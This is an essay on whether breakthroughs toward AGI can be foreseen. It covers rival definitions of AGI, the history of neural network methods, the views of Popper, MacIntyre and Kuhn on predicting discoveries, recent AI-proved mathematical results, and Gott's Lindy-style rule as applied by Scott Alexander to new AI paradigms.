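# Long-term breakthroughs toward AGI: how far they can be anticipated and whether strategy takes them into account

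## What counts as a breakthrough toward AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. In September 2026 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both said it had arrived or was arriving. As the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither defined the term, and no generally accepted test exists.

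AGI could come through incremental progress or through a breakthrough. Incremental progress means enlarging, tuning or recombining methods already in use. A breakthrough is a new idea or method that makes possible what more of the existing method would not have achieved in the same time. The distinction matters for planning because forecasters can extend a trend of incremental progress but have much less evidence for predicting a discovery that nobody has made yet.

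### Rival definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can work wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001.

Later definitions differ in how capable a system must be to count as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a lower threshold, roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, weights each at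 10%, and calls a system AGI when it scores 100%. On this test, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though newer models have since overtaken both. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to go on learning from recent experience.

A later model that was perfect at the other nine abilities but still could not retain what it learned would score 90%, and would not be AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It might well be AGI under OpenAI's charter if written notes and searchable files let it do most paid work anyway. The choice of definition therefore affects when AGI arrives, and can also determine whether reaching it requires the missing ability and perhaps an undiscovered method of supplying it.

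Some people set the bar for AGI low enough that existing models already meet it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, were general but barely articulate. On the basis of that generality, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. More data about what the models can do will not settle this kind of argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute over "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, in which the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted.

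Forecast dates for AGI depend heavily on how it is defined, so two dates are comparable only if they refer to the same thing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, review eight definitions and cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, although the two targets sound almost alike. Some forecasters avoid the term AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, instead predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked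 its panelists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 2050. Their definition was demanding. As Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, it requires AGI to outdo the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

Most definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Burnell and colleagues make this choice explicitly for their list of ten faculties. AGI built with a new method would count just as much as AGI built by scaling up today's methods, so the definitions leave open how AGI might be reached.

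### The methods behind today's models

A neural network is a program built from many simple units. Each unit adds up numbers from other units, weighting some more than others, and passes on a result. The weights, also called parameters, hold what the network has learned. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described such units mathematically in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s adjusted its own weights from examples. Networks with several layers were harder to train because it was unclear which weights had caused a mistake. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the error at the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would reduce it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986, and today's leading models still learn this way.

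Deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, received less attention than other methods for years, until a network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Most of AlexNet's basic design dated from the 1980s and 1990s. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had a very large set of labelled photographs, which their predecessors lacked, and graphics chips gave them much more compute (the computing power used to train or run an AI system).

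The transformer is the network design behind today's LLMs. Earlier language networks mostly read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, which made them slow to train and often poor at using information from distant words. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google, proposed dropping the running summary. A transformer instead uses an operation called attention, which compares all the words in a passage with one another and learns which are relevant to which. These comparisons run in parallel, so training can make good use of many chips at once. That made it attractive to scale models up by giving them more compute, data and parameters. As a transformer grows, it gets better at predicting the next word in a very large body of text, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve. Researchers call the formulas for such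 curves scaling laws.

Training on human feedback turned these text predictors into assistants. A raw LLM continues a text rather than answering questions. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the LLM by rewarding answers that the second model rates highly. When OpenAI tried this at scale in 2022, raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of an untuned model with 175 billion. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT, which OpenAI built with the same technique, had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

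The next development was the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers train such models by applying reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming, and rewarding the chains that end correctly. They can also use more compute after training, by letting a model think longer about a hard question. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, identifies four drivers of progress and finds that all are still working: the original training on text, reinforcement learning, compute used when the model answers, and the software that lets a model act as an agent.

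### Increment, evolution and paradigm shift

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts, which helps in judging which of these steps were breakthroughs. They describe the current paradigm as a large transformer that learns from human-made text, goes through several stages of tuning, and then keeps its parameters frozen while reasoning and tools improve its performance in use. Evolutions are additions that a large research community is already pursuing on frontier-scale models, such as near-unlimited context (the amount of material a model can take into account at once) or continual learning after release. They expect AGI to need some of these additions. Paradigm shifts are more drastic, "completely novel architectures or optimization procedures", and their examples include analog computing and networks that imitate the electrical spikes of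 real neurons.

An advance that builds on existing methods can be either incremental or a breakthrough. Extending a model's context through gradual engineering is incremental. A working method of continual learning would be a breakthrough, even if it still used the transformer, provided that more of the same training could not have produced continual learning in the same time. A paradigm shift is a breakthrough that replaces a field's basic method.

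The scheme sorts ideas partly by how different they are from current practice and partly by how many people are working on them. This is a weakness because the two do not always go together. For example, *From AGI to ASI* presents world models, meaning internal simulations of how an environment behaves, both as a possible paradigm shift and as a research direction within the current paradigm.

The transformer is similarly hard to classify in hindsight. It was a new architecture that displaced the older language networks within a few years, and Genewein and colleagues cite it as their example of a breakthrough. But attention was not new in 2017. Translation was a busy field, and its researchers had been adding attention to the older networks since 2014. The transformer kept attention, dropped much of the rest, and was still trained by backpropagation. It is probably fairest to call it a paradigm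 shift in language processing and an evolution in the history of neural networks.

Experts disagree more openly about reasoning training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it a new paradigm in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, while Genewein and colleagues place it inside the current one. They disagree about what counts as a new paradigm much more than about the facts. For Amodei, the paradigm shifts whenever "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit" or developers add a new kind of scaling. Reasoning training easily meets that test, since at that early stage spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Genewein and colleagues look for a change in the underlying machinery, which reasoning training did not bring. By the definitions above, it looks like a breakthrough without a paradigm shift, since it added a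 stage to training without replacing anything, but that could change. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to match and even overtake the original text training in compute, and an addition that uses most of the compute is on its way to being the basic method.

Amodei's essay also helps with smaller advances. Developers constantly find what Amodei calls compute multipliers, ideas that give the same performance for less compute: often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. One can convert these into time. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. If that continues, an idea with multiplier *m* brings a given performance forward by

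years gained = ln *m* / ln 4.

Scaling alone would then match a multiplier of 1.2 in about seven weeks, a multiplier of 2 in half a year, and a multiplier of 10 in about twenty months. But if AGI depends on an idea that supplies an ability no amount of extra compute would, extending the trend in compute will not show when AGI will arrive. The estimates in weeks and months are rough because, as Amodei concedes, a single scaling curve is a crude average over tasks, and one idea may greatly improve mathematical ability without improving memory.

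Outsiders can also mistake an incremental advance for a breakthrough. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Amodei argued that R1 essentially replicated o1, and that the low cost of the model it was built on should have been expected because costs were already falling. He runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls against China, so his judgment is not neutral, but his method of comparing an advance with what the trend would have delivered by the same date is sound.

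### Content, timing and consequences

A forecast about a breakthrough can concern what the idea will be, when someone will find it, or what it will make possible. A forecaster can get one of these right without the others. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) describes the transformer completely, down to the equations, and reports tests on translation and English parsing, but it contains no forecast of ChatGPT. Conversely, researchers who list continual learning as a missing ingredient can describe in some detail what it would allow, without knowing how to do it or how long it will take.

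People can also forecast roughly when a breakthrough will come without knowing what it will be. Genewein and colleagues call it nearly impossible to predict the changes that true paradigm shifts will bring, but add that nobody should dismiss the possibility of such shifts for that reason. They still make a loose, conditional forecast of timing, since they expect these shifts to come when evolutions of the current paradigm hit a ceiling.

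Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software spreads much faster, as ChatGPT showed, but someone who correctly predicts a discovery may still be wrong by years about when its effects will appear.

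Breakthroughs toward AGI raise three questions: whether a breakthrough is necessary or sufficient for AGI, whether anyone can foresee it, and whether governments and companies allow for it in their strategies.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If scaling alone would reach AGI, no breakthrough is needed, but an unexpected one could still reach it first. If a breakthrough is needed, people may be able to predict roughly when it will come but not what it will be, or the reverse. A government can prepare for a discovery that nobody can describe, for instance by agreeing in advance on an observable event that will trigger a change of policy, and it can also ignore one that specialists saw coming. A strategy that leaves out breakthroughs is not necessarily mistaken, since the omission does little harm if today's methods are enough and rival discoveries are remote.

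## Can a discovery be predicted before it is made?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because nobody can predict what people will come to know. If that holds without qualification, nobody can forecast a breakthrough toward AGI. Popper was arguing against historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws that social scientists can use to predict the future. He had developed the book's main arguments by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. By 1957, as *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, he believed he had refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

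### Popper's argument

The core of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

Popper went on to conclude that there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and that historicism collapses.

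Popper thought that even someone who regards ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept that knowledge influences history. Herbert Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, a review of Popper's book, agreed but replied that history also conditions the growth of knowledge. That would help a forecaster if the conditions of a period largely determined its discoveries. Simultaneous discoveries suggest that they sometimes do. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which formulas are hard to calculate. The companies had worked independently, according to the Czech news site Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought their techniques looked similar. But the two companies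 build similar models and apply them to the same famous problems, so the coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks. By contrast, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Michael Nielsen* that aliens would probably have a very different science and technology from ours, which would mean that there is no single order of discovery for a forecaster to rely on.

The conclusion follows less strictly from the premises than it first appears, because new knowledge strongly influences history but does not influence everything equally. A demographer can say a good deal about the number of pensioners in 2040 without guessing at future science. Popper accepted this in his preface, where he allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions and limited his refutation to history in so far as new knowledge affects it. Some of Marx's defenders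 make a similar argument. According to Mises Wire, a publication of the libertarian Mises Institute, they object that Marx described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. Many AI forecasts are conditional too. "If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs will use about a thousand times as much in five years" is arithmetic, and Popper's argument does not apply to it. Forecasting becomes difficult when somebody finds an idea that changes what the compute can do.

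Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge. If a scientist could work out today, on good grounds, exactly what she will discover next year, she would already know it, so it would not be next year's discovery. Popper extended the argument to calculating machines and to societies of predictors working together, so more forecasters or a better computer would not avoid the problem.

A little notation shows how far this reaches. Let *K* be everything a community knows today, and let *d* be a discovery outside *K*. A forecast that states *d* in full, with adequate grounds for believing it, puts *d* into *K*, which is a contradiction. But the contradiction arises only if the forecast contains *d*. These forecasts do not:

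- Someone will solve problem *Q* by year *T*.
- Discoveries of this kind come about *r* times a century.

A forecaster can predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution, provided it is clear what would count as one. Estimating how often discoveries occur requires only a record of past discoveries, though turning that record into a waiting time is difficult. Popper, who rejected induction, would have objected to basing such an estimate on the past. This is a separate and far more general objection, which applies equally to extrapolating the growth of compute.

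The argument also concerns what a community can predict about itself. A company that has made a discovery in private can easily predict that the rest of the world will learn of it.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre turned Popper's point into a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realizes, aghast, that nobody is going to invent the wheel now, because the forecaster has just invented it by explaining it. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept makes no sense, since anyone predicting it would have to say what the concept is.

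The story is convincing because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing one. For many other inventions, the description is a small part of the work. People described flying machines for centuries before they could build one, and physicists can already explain in detail how a fusion power station would work.

The forecaster could also have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. This names the problem without describing the wheel, but it is much vaguer, and sledges, log rollers or a tame ox would have fulfilled it. Forecasters of breakthroughs constantly face this trade-off. The less they say about how a thing will work, the more likely they are to be right, but the less useful the forecast is. In 2010, someone could have correctly predicted that machine translation would get much better without inventing anything, but anyone who described a network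 that compares all the words in a passage with one another, in parallel, would have been well on the way to inventing the transformer.

### Discoveries described in advance

Some discoveries can be predicted, as the Higgs boson was. In 1964 Peter Higgs and two other groups of physicists independently worked out how certain particles could acquire mass. The mechanism implied a new particle, the Higgs boson, which experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found in 2012. The theory predicted much about how the particle would behave, but not its mass or when it would be found.

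A defender of Popper could reasonably reply that the new idea was the theory, proposed in 1964, and that the 2012 result only tested it. Nobody in 1950 predicted the Higgs mechanism. This is right about the theory, but the 2012 result was surely a growth of knowledge too, because physicists had not known whether the particle existed and had spent billions on a machine to find out. If only the original idea counts, then the unpredictable part of a discovery may be over decades before the part that changes anything, and a government that watched for such ideas would have time to prepare.

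Confirming a correct theory can take many centuries. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes around the sun, which implied that the stars should appear to shift over the year. Nobody could see them shift, and the Athenians dismissed the theory. Patel notes in the introduction to *Michael Nielsen* that astronomers first measured the shift in 1838.

Mathematics offers clearer cases, because mathematicians can state exactly what they expect to be true without having a proof. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured, roughly, that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about large amounts of random data. An AI proved the conjecture in 2026, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that his prediction was right. The Unique Games Conjecture, posed by Subhash Khot, implies that many optimization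 problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI published a proof among 372 results on October 6, 2026. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for much of her career, and had candidate codes (mathematical constructions for spreading out information) that she thought it might use. The AI's proof used none of them. In messages reproduced in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz described "a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". Khot had predicted the theorem correctly, but a leading specialist had not anticipated the method used to prove it.

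Conjectures can also be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems, was disproved in the same autumn.

### A surprise about matrix multiplication

Experts had a strong but mistaken expectation about matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in a neural network. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81, and researchers have lowered the exponent further since. The exponent cannot go below 2, because just writing down the *n*² entries of the answer takes *n*² steps.

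Many researchers thought the exponent of matrix multiplication would eventually reach 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions rested on a sense of how the world should be. It also said that the method behind decades of improvements had reached its limit with the latest record, so specialists could already see that further progress would need a different one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in 2. He was skeptical but had no strong argument for a higher number.

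The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Google DeepMind lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 in August 2026, OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October, and on November 24 OpenAI proved that no method can do better. Researchers had misjudged the value, but some were more surprised by the proof. Aaronson had expected that proving any limit above 2 would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the most famous problem in the field.

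Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, did not foresee the proof that 2.25 is optimal for matrix multiplication. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he describes what he would have predicted in October. Either someone would beat 2.25, or there would be no improvement for a long time ("perhaps 23 days or 35 days given current AI") and he would start to suspect that 2.25 was optimal. It never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. He compares this to the ancient problem of trisecting an angle with a ruler and compass, which people were long sure was impossible, although they had no proof and no notion of what a proof of impossibility would be.

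This is close to what MacIntyre had in mind, although Gasarch did know what a lower bound was, but the possibility was missing from his list. A forecaster who divides the future into scenarios and gives each a probability can also leave out a possibility, and the probabilities will still add up to 100%.

The practical effects were easier to predict. Aaronson was stunned, but NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* said the result is mainly theoretical, so readers shouldn't expect ChatGPT to speed up overnight.

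### When will someone settle P versus NP?

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with access to the data can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions can't be solved quickly.

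Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP but disagree about how soon it might be proved. Aaronson lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the problem. On November 24, 2026, he wrote that a proof could come tomorrow or in a year and that nobody knew. The next day, after the matrix multiplication result, he wrote, according to Root.cz, that for the first time he felt a proof might not be far off. Fortnow wrote on December 3 that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine".

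Fortnow's reason is that a proof has to rule out every efficient method, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and that researchers have no real understanding of why computation works as well as it does. He compares using LLMs on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. A reader named Patrick replied in the comments that people could have said the same about the Kepler conjecture, which states the densest way to stack spheres. A proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually found one using techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed the problem. Patrick added that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. If so, a prediction about one lifetime would have to account for centuries of work.

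The main question is whether a proof needs ideas far removed from anything available. The recent evidence seems to favor Aaronson, though not by much. Researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, and a research program called Geometric Complexity Theory had aimed to prove it. Aaronson notes that the successful proofs did not use that program. They took a more direct route that ended in diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. So an old technique in a new combination solved a problem that had seemed to need an elaborate new theory. Still, VP ≠ VNP concerns only calculations built from addition and multiplication, and efficient programs in general can do much more.

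Fortnow's record also counts a little against such a long-range negative forecast. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he writes that he failed to imagine that it would find the proofs itself in under five years, and that he has given up predicting what it will prove next. He makes an exception for P versus NP, which he thinks requires techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. He could be right, but Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power in 1933 showed that even experts should be wary of great confidence that something will not happen. A different weakness of Aaronson's feeling is that he attached no date or probability to it, so nobody will be able to say that it was wrong.

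A forecaster of AGI has a harder job than either of them because people don't agree on what would count as AGI, whereas mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof of P ≠ NP, and a computer can check it.

### Kuhn and the view from inside a paradigm

The best-known account of how radically new ideas take over is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a paradigm. A paradigm is a shared body of theory, methods and model solutions that gives them a sense of which problems they can expect to solve. Occasionally a result does not fit, and they usually put it aside or explain it later. But if serious anomalies persist, the field may lose confidence and enter a crisis, in which people try out rival ideas. One of these may become the new paradigm, changing the questions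 as well as the answers. Kuhn thought that supporters of the old and new paradigms partly talk past each other.

Forecasting from inside a paradigm should therefore work fairly well for puzzles and badly for revolutions, but it is hard to tell in advance which kind of problem you have. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of it. He later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. Mercury's orbit made sense only in 1915, when Albert Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's account of gravity. The two anomalies had looked like the same sort of puzzle, and nothing available to Le Verrier in 1859 showed that Mercury's would require new physics.

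More engineering may solve continual learning in roughly the way AI researchers expect, just as astronomers found Neptune close to its predicted position. But the expected solution may not exist, like Vulcan, the planet astronomers proposed to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. General relativity later explained the anomaly without a new planet.

A crisis is an unreliable warning that a revolution is coming. Kuhn thought a crisis could also end with normal science solving the problem, or with the field setting it aside for a later generation. Revolutions in AI can also come without a crisis. In late 2016, Google switched its translation service to the kind of language network that preceded the transformer, and was delighted with it. The transformer paper appeared in June 2017.

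Kuhn also observed that the people who invent new paradigms are usually young or new to the field. If that is true of AI, a survey of established experts will tend to miss what the newcomers are working on. His account probably fits AI less well in another respect, because AI researchers run old and new methods on the same tests, whereas physicists with rival theories could disagree about what a good explanation was. AlexNet's error rate in 2012 settled much of the argument about deep learning quite quickly. Shared tests help people recognize a paradigm shift soon after it happens, which is useful for policy, but they do little to help anyone predict one.

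### DeepMind's claim about paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind judge that the changes from true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict. Taken literally, this is a claim about the consequences of such shifts. It is most plausible for a method that nobody can yet describe, even by what it would do. The claim is too strong for a breakthrough that people can already describe in that way, such as continual learning, because an AI able to learn a job over several months could plainly replace more workers than one that starts from scratch each day.

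They are less clear about whether the content of a paradigm shift can be predicted. They define paradigm shifts as completely novel, so almost by definition nobody can describe one in advance, and MacIntyre's argument applies in full. But researchers have worked for decades on two of their examples, analog computing and spiking networks. Either these would not be true paradigm shifts, or people can foresee the general content of some shifts and lack only the details needed to make them work.

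Genewein and colleagues do not claim to predict when shifts will come. Their rule that shifts come when current methods hit a ceiling resembles Kuhn's view that revolutions follow crises, and the transformer is a counterexample to both. Even if the rule holds, it doesn't give a date. They think AI's recent pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that today's paradigm might equally well reach its limits by then. They are more comfortable forecasting compute, which has grown steadily for a decade or more, than what the compute will make possible. They also warn that when growth is exponential, small uncertainties about its rate soon make forecasts enormously uncertain, so a median forecast may be of little use to decision makers. A planner who accepts this would ask for the whole range of dates, including the early ones that the forecaster thinks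 unlikely.

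## Estimating how long a breakthrough will take

Forecasters can estimate how long the next breakthrough will take without knowing what it will be, using the dates of similar past breakthroughs and the time since the last one. The estimate is crude and depends heavily on which past events count as similar. But it includes the possibility that the breakthrough comes soon, which people tend to leave out when they argue that AGI needs a new idea and must therefore be far away.

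### The time since the last breakthrough

The simplest method uses one number, the time since the last event. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a geyser in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). If you know only that the geyser last erupted 10 minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour seems quite likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, one that soon seems extremely unlikely, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of a long wait.

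The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned this intuition into a formula. Suppose the last event was *s* years ago, and the full gap between it and the next one will be *T* years. If now is a random moment in that gap, the fraction *s*/*T* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait will last more than *t* further years only if *T* is greater than *s* + *t*, which means that *s*/*T* is less than *s*/(*s* + *t*). A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 has a probability *x* of being less than *x*, so

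chance of waiting more than *t* years = *s* / (*s* + *t*).

The median wait is *s*, the value of *t* that makes this one half. The 25th percentile is *s*/3, the value that makes it three quarters, so there is a 25% chance that the event will come within a third of the time that has already passed. There is also a 25% chance that the wait will be more than three times the time already passed, and a 10% chance that it will be more than nine times. For the geysers, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the hour in one case and a chance of about one in 900 million in the other.

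Gott first used this reasoning in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years, the range the formula gives with 50% confidence (Ord, 2023, *The Lindy Effect*). The wall fell 20 years after his visit.

Many people know the rule as Lindy's law, a name the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot gave it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians who gathered at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. In Mandelbrot's version the *average* future equals the past, whereas in Gott's the *median* future does. Ord points out that both can't be true at once. In Gott's version very long waits are common enough to make the average infinite, so a planner who uses it has to work with percentiles. Mandelbrot's version squares Gott's formula, which lowers the median wait to about 0.4*s*.

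Ord also derives Gott's formula without assuming a random moment. Suppose breakthroughs come at a constant rate of *k* per year. The chance of waiting more than *t* more years is then e^(−*kt*), however long you have waited already. Nobody knows *k*, so suppose that at the start every value from zero to some high limit seems equally likely. After *s* years without a breakthrough, the high values look implausible, because a breakthrough would probably have happened by now. Averaging e^(−*kt*) over all values of *k*, with less weight on the implausible ones, gives *s*/(*s* + *t*) again, or very nearly. Although the process hasn't changed, the forecast gets longer as the years pass because the forecaster learns that the rate is probably low.

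### Alexander's argument about new paradigms

Alexander applied the rule to AGI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He was answering people who think that LLMs can never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far off to worry about. He mostly doesn't dispute the first two claims, but argues that the third doesn't follow from them.

Alexander first asks how new the paradigm would have to be. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning as well. Prominent skeptics mostly think the field went wrong later, with LLMs. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning without being an LLM, and Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. The missing advance would then be about as big as the transformer, or perhaps as big as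 deep learning itself.

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally big advance, and a 25% chance of one within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years for another advance of that size, and a 25% chance of one within about five. On this argument, even someone who is sure that LLMs are a dead end should allow a 25% chance that their replacement will exist by about 2029 if it is as big an advance as the transformer, or by about 2031 if it is as big as deep learning.

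The same formula also gives substantial probability to the long waits that skeptics expect. It gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 81. Alexander's numbers are a good reply to the claim that AGI cannot come soon because it needs a new paradigm, but they would be a bad reason to expect a new paradigm soon.

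Developers would also normally need time after inventing a method to get the most out of it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that developers spent most of those years scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

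The recent history of reasoning models supports this. DeepSeek released one four months after OpenAI did. But companies could add reasoning training to models they already had and run it on the same chips. A new architecture might need different software and data, and a method based on analog computing would need different hardware, which takes years to design and manufacture. The transformer spread quickly partly because it suited the chips of the time. Alexander is probably right about methods that run well on today's data centers, but too optimistic about the others.

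He goes further and argues that a new paradigm may cause hardly any delay. He thinks the leading companies won't risk much on alternatives while LLMs keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, they will spend a few confused months trying out existing proposals, and then progress will resume. So the best forecast is to extend the current trend, even for someone who thinks LLMs will fall short.

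This argument only works if one of those proposals is good enough. If none is, the companies will have to wait for a new idea like everyone else, which could take anything from months to decades. The 25% figures also count slightly against the argument. If the companies with the most compute are neglecting alternatives, the search is going more slowly than it could, and a forecast based on how long past searches took may be too short. But if progress stalled, a very large number of researchers would start looking for the same thing at once, which has never happened before in AI.

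### What else a forecaster knows

Gott tested his rule on 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays that were running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all within the 95% range he had given them. He did about as well with 313 world leaders, of whom 94% left power, or seemed likely to, within the range. These results are less impressive than they sound because the range is so wide. It predicts that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. For a play that had been open for a year, the prediction would have been correct if the play had closed anywhere between nine days and 39 years later.

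The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the usual arguments for Gott's rule are wrong. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he explains that half the members of any large group of things, chosen without regard to age, will be in the first half of their lives. This is true but trivial. Once you know how old a particular thing is, the chance that it is in the first half of its life depends on what you already believed about how long such things last. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that each of the six oldest would die before reaching twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age. Gott declined the bets, and Caves would have won all six.

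Caves accepts the rule when nobody can identify a natural time scale for the thing in question. One of his baseball examples is a better comparison for breakthroughs than dogs are, because it concerns an event that can happen repeatedly. The Chicago Cubs won the World Series in 1908 and did not win it again until 2016. In 2008, the rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without a title. If each of the league's 30 teams had an equal chance every year, the probability was only 3.5%.

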